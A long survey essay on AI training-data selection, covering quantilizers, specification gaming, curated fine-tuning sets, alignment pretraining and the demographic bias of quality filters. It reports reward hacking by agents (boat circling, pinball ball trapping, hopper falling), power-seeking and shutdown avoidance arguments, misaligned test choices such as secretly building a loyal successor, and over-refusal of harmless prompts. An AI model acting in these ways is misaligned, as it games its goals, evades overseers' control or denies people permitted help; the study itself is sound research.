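The choice of cutoff can matter much more when there are only a few options. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the highest-scoring of three possible answers is the worst one, and it makes up 2% of the pool. Keeping only the top 2% would always return that answer, while keeping the top 51% would return the best answer 96% of the time.

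Later researchers have tried to use measurements to choose how strongly to select. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the number of samples in best-of-n at which true quality peaks. But it needs some answers whose true quality is known, and Taylor's method was meant for cases where nobody can measure what the score leaves out.

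Another idea is to discard the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom. In a 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, Alex Altair asks why quantilizers don't do this. Under Taylor's assumptions, it would lower the score without adding safety, because the harm could be anywhere in the ranking. Cutting off the top makes sense if a developer has evidence that harm clusters among the highest scores.

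### When hidden value has no upper limit

Taylor's proof assumes that an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. Carey splits an action's real worth into the score and a hidden value that may be positive or negative, and assumes that the hidden value averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. If no action's hidden value exceeds some ceiling b, a quantilizer's average hidden value is at least

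−k/q − (1/q − 1) · b.

With b at zero, this is Taylor's limit. With b = 1, k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, it is −99.1.

For example, suppose 99% of human acts do a hidden good of 1 and the remaining 1% do a hidden harm of 99.1. The average is −0.001, so the pool looks almost harmless. If the harmful 1% are also the top-scoring 1%, the quantilizer picks only those. Selection has then removed the good acts that offset the harm. As b grows, the guarantee becomes useless.

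Carey proved which method has the best guarantee in each case:

| Hidden value of an action | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit either way | Imitating |

In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous system belongs in the bottom row because its actions could have huge consequences in either direction. That leaves plain imitation as the only method with any guarantee, and it doesn't improve on people.

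Carey thinks Taylor's assumption may be reasonable for narrower tasks. Doing moderately better than people must be enough for the task, and people must put everything important into either the score or their demonstrations. The system must not exclude rare actions with enormous unseen benefits. Some fairly common actions must also score well above average, or there is nothing to gain. Carey leaves open whether any important real task meets all these conditions.

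### Rewards that are sometimes wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It studies agents that receive false rewards in some situations. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by going in circles and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

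They first proved that if any reward might be false in any way, no agent can do more than halve its worst-case losses. So they assumed that at most a small fraction of situations have false rewards, that good situations are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any situation and stay there. Their quantilizing agent explores every situation, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold.

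Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and are false in at most 0.1% of situations. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 3.2% of situations pass it. Even if every situation with a false reward passes, these make up only about 3.2% of the agent's choices. The agent therefore earns a true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is within about 0.06 of the maximum. Under the same assumptions, an agent that simply pursued the observed reward could lose almost all of the true reward.

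This version doesn't use a human pool. Its safety depends on good options greatly outnumbering false ones. In a small experiment, Everitt and colleagues put agents on a grid of 25 squares, where one square paid an observed reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four others were truly worth 0.9. With four good squares, the quantilizing agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. A standard learning agent got 0.009 because it settled on the false square, and one that only added randomness to its choices got 0.11. With only one good square, the quantilizing agents' average fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, and the strictest threshold did worst.

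Having many high-reward options also doesn't guarantee that a random choice among them is safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent picks among high-reward plans instead of situations, hundreds of plans may all get their reward from the same false source. Similarly, a hundred differently worded answers could all score highly with a reward model by using the same trick.

### A test on human demonstrations

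Carey also tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games. In each game, the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted.

| Game | Recordings | Score used for ranking | Real goal | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, similar at larger q |
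| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

For each game, Carey ranked the recordings by the given score and trained neural networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the given score.

The reinforcement learners did what Taylor would have feared. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. All three got high scores but did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers did better at it in every game.

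However, imitating everyone's play also avoided these failures, so avoiding them doesn't show that selection improves on imitation. Selection clearly did better than imitation only in Hopper, with the strictest cut. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to Hopper, because the hidden value there has no upper limit. Video Pinball does meet Taylor's assumption, but the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in that game.

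The amount of data may explain some of this. The top 1% is about 38 recordings in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, stricter cuts didn't clearly raise the score that Carey selected for, so the networks probably failed to learn the selected play. Hopper also had the advantage that human players who leaned forward more tended to do better at the real goal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and three small games are weak evidence either way. It does show that a guarantee about an ideal quantilizer may not apply to a network trained on a few dozen examples.

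### Where a trusted pool comes from

Demski and Garrabrant's most basic question is where designers would get a trusted pool. Taylor's limit on harm is a multiple of the harm already in the pool. If one human act in a hundred does harm of size 1, the limit guarantees nothing when designers keep only the top-rated 1%, because every kept act could be harmful.

Most of the protection comes from the choice of pool. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered a quantilizer whose pool contains every possible outcome in equal shares. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. For any three values, the ways of assigning them to these outcomes that make survival more likely than death outnumber those that make death more likely by at least two to one. Survival is harmless in Pac-Man,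 but the same counting argument applies to any action that keeps more options open, including gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Picking at random from the top 10% of this pool does not remove the tendency, but using a pool of human behavior might, if the people in it rarely grab power.

*Explained simply quantilizers* proposes sampling many times from a pretrained language model that has had no further training, then picking at random among the best samples. Ordinary best-of-n works too, since best-of-10, like a top-10% cut, can make an output at most ten times as likely as it was under the original model.

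This makes it a little surprising that LessWrong's page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and that in 2026 a contributor to the newsletter of the research organization Forethought still described training one as an open problem. Sampling works when a good enough answer turns up within a few hundred or thousand tries. If the useful plan is one in a billion, sampling takes too much computation, and designers would need a system that searches for good plans while staying within the cap. At that q, the cap is also a billion, so the pool would already have to be almost perfectly safe.

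A model that predicts with near certainty what one person will do next leaves almost nothing to select from. Pooling data from many people restores the variety but also brings in people the designers have less reason to trust.

The pool of behavior can also change once people know how they will be scored. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gave the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Carey replied that selecting teachers above a threshold works if the amount of fake performance in the pool is limited, but that there may be no such limit if all teachers exploit the test as much as they can.

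### Long tasks and successors

The cap of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system makes a top-10% choice at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they were among people. If harm simply adds up from step to step, the total is still at most ten times the human total. But a hundred bank transfers may each look ordinary and together amount to fraud, which a limit on each step does not prevent.

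Selecting whole plans fixes this, because a top-10% cut over complete plans has a cap of 10 however long the plans are. LessWrong's page lists 2018 work by Vanessa Kosoy that extends quantilizing to decision problems with many steps. The improvement is smaller, though, since the best tenth of human plans will usually score lower than a plan that takes a top-tenth action at every step.

Training on top-rated answers has an advantage here, because raters usually judge the complete answer. A method that instead cut just the bottom 10% of the probability at every token would have a cap of more than 10²² over 500 tokens. Selecting complete records is harder for agents that work for hours, since few people can judge the whole record of their work.

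Demski and Garrabrant also note that nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to preserve its own design when it improves itself or builds another agent. It might hand its task to a maximizer, which would score very well. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre by the standards of the pool. If one human act in a million launches an unrestricted maximizer, a top-1% cut raises that to at most one in 10,000. This is a decent answer for a system that writes letters, but it doesn't help much for one that imitates AI engineers, because building optimizers is a normal part of their work.

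Some later work on "soft" optimization, which seeks agents that pursue goals without pushing them to extremes, moves further from Taylor's design. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes doing without a utility function, on the grounds that even a quantilizer relies on a stand-in for what people want. This removes the score that selection could push too far, but it also leaves developers no obvious way to use ratings.

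### How far real training meets the conditions

A single round of selecting top-rated training data often stays within the cap. When Zeng and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tenth of their examples, the cap was a tenfold increase, and long answers and refusal phrases became more common by much smaller factors. But the caps multiply over repeated rounds, and the preference optimization and reinforcement learning that usually follow have no such cap. A finished assistant is therefore not a quantilizer, even if all its example answers came from the top 10%.

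Imitation is also never exact. A quantilizer only takes actions from its pool, but a trained model gives some probability to actions that nobody in the pool took, and Carey's theorems don't limit the harm from those. If the most harm an action can do is 1 and a model acts outside the selected set 1% of the time, those actions could add as much as 0.01 to the average harm. In the example with a human average of 0.001, the theorem's limit for selecting the top 10% is also 0.01.

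The pool of human behavior is a weaker point in the argument. Developers choose web text because there is a lot of it, and much of it comes from people nobody would call trusted. Web text also records what people write, but the relevant pool for an agent that spends money or runs code is what people do. Even a pool of good human decisions shows only the harm people do at human speed. The theorem limits harm per act, so a model that acts a million times as often as a person can do a million times the total harm within the same limit.

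The assumption that an answer's hidden value has an upper limit is probably close enough to true for everyday answers, but exceptions are easy to imagine. The failed baker's badly spelled account might have kept a reader from losing their savings. In a pool of medical answers, a clumsy reply might be the one that persuades a reader to have a lump examined. Removing such answers can do harm even if every remaining answer is harmless.

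The cap in Taylor's argument gives good protection against rare disasters but almost none against biases that are already common. At q = 0.1, something that one person in a million does can rise to one in 100,000 at most, but a bias that one person in ten has can take over the entire training mix.

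## The view that good examples are enough to teach good values

People who favor curation can get examples they trust by keeping the set small enough to check by hand. In their view, pretraining has already exposed the model to plenty of writing by careful, decent people, so it needs only a modest number of excellent demonstrations to write like them consistently. If they are right, developers can read, debate and rewrite each example, which nobody can do with millions of ratings.

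### Eighty answers on sensitive questions

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried this on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. They first wrote down what the model should do on eight sensitive topics. On health, for instance, it should not diagnose or prescribe, and it should oppose alternative remedies as a substitute for medicine. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with those positions. Seventy questions were about ordinary subjects such as history and technology, and only ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly.

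They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the 80 answers and had people rate from 1 to 5 how well the results matched the written positions. The raters didn't know which model had produced each answer. For the largest version, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Larger models improved more than small ones. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the models had not just memorized answers.

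Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance, to check whether good writing alone would have the same effect. On an automatic measure of toxicity, these models scored between the originals and the ones trained on the 80 answers. The control is useful but incomplete. The passages weren't answers to questions, so some of the gain in human ratings for the models trained on the 80 answers may come from learning to answer properly, whatever the position. They suggest a better comparison, a training set that expresses the opposite values. Each topic's average also covers only 15 answers per model, so the gain on terrorism could easily be noise.

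The improved answers were not always good, either. When a child asked about a teacher's sexual abuse, the fine-tuned model correctly called it grooming and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" for having a choice. Nothing in the method limits it to good values, and Solaiman and Dennison remark that it could in theory teach a model nearly any position.

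### A thousand examples, and a claim about style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no preference optimization. They took 750 from online forums and how-to pages, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used forum votes to select answers, but not votes alone. It took top-voted answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and dropped any that were written in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. The most popular answers on Reddit were often jokes or trolling, so the examples from there were chosen by hand. The first-person rule would have excluded the failed baker's story, however many votes it had. The "best-rated" answers in this data are therefore the best-rated among those that sound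 like an assistant.

On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that, unlike LIMA, had preference training. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In a separate test, a smaller model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than when trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones.

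Zhou and colleagues propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain this. They suggest that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Style is simple to learn, so a few examples are enough.

If this explanation is right and fine-tuning teaches style, then good examples teach a model good style, and its values must come from somewhere else. *LIMA* provides little evidence on this point. Its training set included 13 prompts with some malice or toxicity, each with a written refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

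### Letting a model choose the examples

Hand-picking examples doesn't scale well, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) automated it in *AlpaGasus*. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of the 52,002 machine-written examples used to train Alpaca, an early open assistant, on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, which is top-q selection with q at about 0.18.

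The model trained on this subset beat the original Alpaca on four sets of test prompts, as judged by GPT-4. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain came from the selection, not just from using less data. Three people compared 160 pairs of answers, and by majority vote the new model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.9 to 38.8 in the smaller version.

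"Less is more" is a slightly misleading summary of these results, because more good data still helped. Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229. The experiment is good evidence that selecting examples by score makes a better assistant, but it measured only whether answers were accurate and well liked, so it doesn't show how selection affects stances, honesty or attitudes to risk.

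### Testing the claim that fine-tuning is superficial

Later tests support part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one model on the *LIMA* examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The models trained on task examples did far better on math and multi-step reasoning questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews work that compared models word by word before and after alignment. It concludes that much of the difference is in a small set of stylistic words, but its own results suggest that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

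*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the most precise version of this view so far. It measures how long a program must be to reach a given level of performance on a task using a pretrained model. Pretraining gives the model the ability to perform strongly, but using that ability can require a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training makes the ability very easy to use, because a program of less than a kilobyte, about the length of a short email, is then enough.

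That result covers math, translation and following instructions, not values, though something similar might well be true of values. Solaiman and Dennison guessed that their 80 answers worked because GPT-3 had already been trained on a lot of text with the same attitudes. On this account, fine-tuning picks out one of the many voices a model learned in pretraining. A developer who wants the assistant to have good values then has to make sure the model learns the right voice in pretraining and pick out that voice in fine-tuning.

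Fine-tuning can fail to pick the right voice even when every example is fine. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on responses that were appropriate in their original context can lead to unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating responses elsewhere. For example, an answer that rightly gives a doctor a patient's history would be a serious breach if given to a stranger. Small sets are attractive because developers can check each example, but checking examples one at a time could miss this problem.

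Good behavior learned from examples of one kind of task may also fail to carry over to another. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that standard alignment training made a misbehaving model act safely in chat-like conversations, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Training on documents in the style of pretraining text removed the misbehavior by breaking the association between cheating on tasks and being bad in general.

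### Moving curation into pretraining

Some researchers have therefore moved the good examples to the start of training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. After the same kind of safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school math problems, which are unrelated to safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

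The rate was 38.8% with raw web text and worse, at 43.8%, with only the safest pages. Adding unsafe pages that a model had rewritten with context and warnings lowered it to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The final step put a warning tag inside unsafe passages so that the model could later steer away from text likely to carry the tag, which lowered the rate to about 8%. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left it at around 30%.

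Some of this improvement may come from the models refusing more requests in general. Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their models refuse too much, reporting a modest problem in one place and none in another. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own model. When they redid its fine-tuning with their own data, the rate dropped to 17.3%, but harmful requests succeeded more often.

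In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower question of whether a model behaves like the AI systems it has read about. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its texts about AI. One training set left out most discussion of AI. Others included extra machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models were then given scenarios and chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after the same post-training.

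| Texts about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad conduct added only near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Mostly removed, then good conduct added | 4% | 7% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the model was told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Removing texts about AI had a moderate effect of 14 points before post-training and 6 points after. Adding examples of good conduct had a much larger effect, and 25 points of it remained after post-training. The effect also appeared on questions for which nobody had written matching documents, where it reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before post-training.

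I would not conclude from this that the models had become good in any broad sense, and neither do Tice and colleagues.

Stories featuring kind AI characters had far less effect than documents written around the test scenarios, and scores on a general personality test hardly changed. Average scores on capability tests fell by two to four points. OLMo-2 7B, an open model the team had not modified, made the misaligned choice in only 8% of cases under the same prompt, so ordinary training can produce a similar rate.

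Minder and colleagues tested values further from the training text. They had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of pretraining documents, judging each document by a written set of principles, and then gave all their models the same fine-tuning. In moral dilemmas that the comments never covered, the 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the one without comments. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the model without comments ranked learning and creativity highest. Removing the harmful documents from the training data, without adding comments, left learning and creativity at the top.

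The advantage in the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning with answers in the same voice as the comments. With that fine-tuning, the advantage shrank but survived further training on 60,000 chemistry examples. The chemistry training weakened refusals far more, raising the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

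The two teams' results differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added near the end of pretraining, whereas Minder and colleagues saw almost no change in values unless the comments were there from the start. Differences in the tests may explain this, since many of Tice's documents described the same situations as the test questions. Developers can curate both early and late. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content from the pretraining data and then training a separate safety model, whose behavior the team merged into the final one.

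### The rival claim: a model must also see bad behavior

The rival claim is that a model also needs bad examples. A model trained only on good text can learn to produce good text, but it may not learn what separates good from bad, because it has nothing to compare. For example, a model that has read only friendly, useful answers has learned that people who ask for instructions get them. When someone asks how to poison a neighbor's dog, nothing in its training distinguishes this request from one for a bread recipe.

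Longpre and colleagues gave early evidence of a cost in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, summarize it, filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and also worse at answering questions in most subject areas. (Whose writing such filters remove is a separate problem.)

Li and colleagues then tested whether the toxic text could make a model easier to correct. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

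| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but became the less toxic of the two after treatment. With preference optimization, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 15% of the training text and rose again at 20%.

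The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the data, suppressing it also suppresses unrelated concepts. With more toxic text, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, and a correction can be more precise. Consistent with this explanation, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity were better at identifying toxic text after 4chan training, by about one percentage point on average.

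In the table, the 4chan text barely helped supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model only good answers, but it helped preference optimization and steering a lot, and both of those methods contrast better with worse. This suggests that knowledge of bad behavior helps mainly when a later method uses it. But the models with 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, and the experiment didn't test adding the same amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the gain could come from more varied data. Toxicity is also mostly a matter of wording, and a model may need more or less exposure to learn about deception.

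### Keeping the bad examples and labeling them

Developers can also keep the bad examples in the training data and label them as bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" marker before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. When using the model, they gave it the "good" marker to continue from.

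In theory this gives the same result as a filter, because a model that has learned the data perfectly will produce only texts from above the threshold when given the "good" marker, in their original proportions. Any difference in practice must come from how an imperfect model generalizes, particularly from what it learned by predicting the bad texts, so comparing the two methods is a fairly clean test of the rival claim.

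Results for labels are encouraging so far, but uneven. Maini and colleagues report that Korbak's method gave lower toxicity than fine-tuning in models of around 100 million parameters. Li and colleagues tried two related methods that attach a toxicity rating to the training text. On one test, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other. On another test, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

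### What would tell the two accounts apart

The existing experiments have mixed results. In *Safety Pretraining*, keeping only the safest pages made models easier to misuse, which fits the rival claim. Yet most of the improvement came from rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so the models could learn about harm without reading the original harmful text. In a more direct test at their smaller scale, Minder and colleagues kept the comments on harmful documents but stopped training the model to predict the documents, and most of the gain in following the written principles disappeared.

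The table from Tice and colleagues has evidence for both sides. A model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21% of the time after post-training, against 34% for the untreated model, as the rival claim predicts. When the same kind of text came near the end of pretraining, the rate was 42%. Once the training data included the documents about good conduct, removing other texts about AI did no harm, and the rate was 7% instead of 9%. But those documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so even this model was trained on descriptions of bad behavior. The simplest reading is that a model needs to learn what bad conduct is and that it is bad, and that raw examples are only one way to teach this.

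The timing of safety measures also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that models were often most robust when they trained on safe text alone at first and measures such as rephrased harmful content were added after 20% to 60% of pretraining. But starting the measures earlier gave a cleaner internal separation between safe and harmful text, which suggests that robustness depends on more than this separation.

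A decisive experiment would train four models on different versions of the same data. The first version keeps the examples of bad behavior, the second replaces them with neutral text of the same length and type, the third keeps them but adds labels, and the fourth replaces them with accounts that describe the bad behavior and reject it. All four models then get the same post-training. If good examples are enough, the second model should behave as well as any other. If models need contrast with bad behavior but not raw examples of it, the second should do worse than the third and fourth, which should be about equal. If models need the raw examples, the fourth should also do worse than the third.

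The researchers should also vary the post-training. A model that has never read bad text might catch up with one that has once preference optimization shows it rejected answers, in which case developers could leave out the bad text until that stage. Or it might catch up after enough good demonstrations, which would favor curation. The tests should include kinds of misconduct that appear in none of the data, and the researchers should repeat the tests after unrelated fine-tuning, because that is when differences between apparently identical models have shown up.

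The main obstacle is computing time. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so training four versions three times each would take about 240,000 hours. Smaller models need much less computing time but could lead to the wrong conclusion. Minder and colleagues found an 18-point gain in moral dilemmas, but only about 2 points in their smaller model.

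## The view that quality filters choose whose writing counts

Developers can read a thousand demonstrations themselves, but they can't read the billion web pages that might go into pretraining. A program selects those pages instead, usually by how closely they resemble writing the developer already trusts. Critics argue that such a filter favors the kinds of people who produced the trusted writing. Several large studies have measured whose pages score low, but very few have checked whether a model trained without those pages expresses different values.

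### How a classifier-based filter works

The Olmo 3 filter described earlier is one example. The developer chooses reference texts to stand for good writing and trains a classifier to tell them from random web pages. For GPT-3, the reference texts were Wikipedia, books and a collection of popular web pages. The classifier scores every page in the crawl between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a reference text, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

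Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a perfect classifier of this kind would compute. If R is how common a type of page is among the reference texts and W is how common it is in the crawl, then

score = R / (R + W).

Suppose encyclopedia-style biographies make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.5% of the web, while personal stories make up 10% of the reference texts and 20% of the web. The biographies score 0.8 and the stories score 0.33. The stories score lower, even though they are five times as common as the biographies among the reference texts, because they make up an even larger share of the web. The calculation doesn't include whether a page is true or useful.

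### Student newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) first examined who was behind the reference texts, using a public copy of a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Just 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were British and American news outlets. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

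They then rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School papers suit the question because they share a genre, and a school's location links its articles to public data on the surrounding area.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, topic affected the score most. An article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

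For 968 schools, Gururangan and colleagues compared each newspaper's average score with local conditions. Each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point, holding the others fixed:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of local adults holding a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

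These effects are small individually, but they add up. Suppose one school has 400 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another has 1,600 students and is in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between them. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which money alone doesn't explain.

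The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools. It doesn't control for topic, so some of the gap may arise because students in cities write more about national politics. The sample also includes only schools that used a particular website template, so the poorest and richest schools are probably missing.

A school newspaper's average score has correlations of about 0.3 in size with home values, education and rural population. In the earlier bell-curve example, a top-10% cut with that correlation moved an unscored trait by half a standard deviation. But developers select single pages, whose scores lack the benefit of averaging, which removes much of the noise from a school's score. The correlation for single articles is therefore probably a good deal weaker, and the shift smaller.

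Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing. Scores did not detectably differ between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, so the filter would let through misinformation written in a professional style. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more than the grade, with essays about advertising scoring 67 points higher than those on the baseline question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction.

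Gururangan and colleagues point out that none of these standards is neutral either. Literary prizes, for instance, have mostly gone to white men. Still, a filter that can't separate reliable from unreliable news is a poor way to decide which claims a model should learn.

### Removal rates by dialect, occupation and identity

Older filters were often cruder. The developers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% belonged to largely sexual topics, and others were about medicine, law or politics.

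*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about me" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had written them, then ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. One filter used nearly the same reference texts as GPT-3's. It kept 37% of game developers' pages when set to keep only the top 10% of all pages, and removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when set to remove only the bottom 10%. Pages by people in lower-prestige occupations scored slightly worse overall.

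Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages generally did better than organizations' pages, the opposite of what they had expected. This was partly because companies post so many short product listings. A page's topic also usually predicted its score better than the writer's location did, so quality filters seem to select people largely by what they write about.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora for African American Language. Their counts for C4 imply that the word list removed 37% of the documents their classifier labeled as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents. FineWeb, a large web corpus, has roughly 300 such documents per million, while FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, has 9 per million. One would expect a filter for textbook-like pages to remove most everyday speech, but a roughly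 thirtyfold drop is still very large.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. Thirteen gave African American Language lower average scores than White Mainstream English. The test compared scores and not removal rates, which depend on where a developer sets the cutoff. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, even though one of the critics' main complaints is that Wikipedia's editors are a narrow group.

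A weakness of the test is that it used texts an automatic classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. When native speakers checked texts from C4 with ratings that high, they found features of the dialect in less than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, which any sensible filter should rate low. The speakers judged that 51% of the texts with such features probably didn't come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Loosening a filter would let in a lot of this material along with genuine African American Language.

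*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited a different type of filter, designed to remove harmful text. It tested two word lists, two toxicity classifiers and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of sentences that one word list and two of the guardrails flagged.

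| People mentioned | Shutterstock word list | Llama-Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

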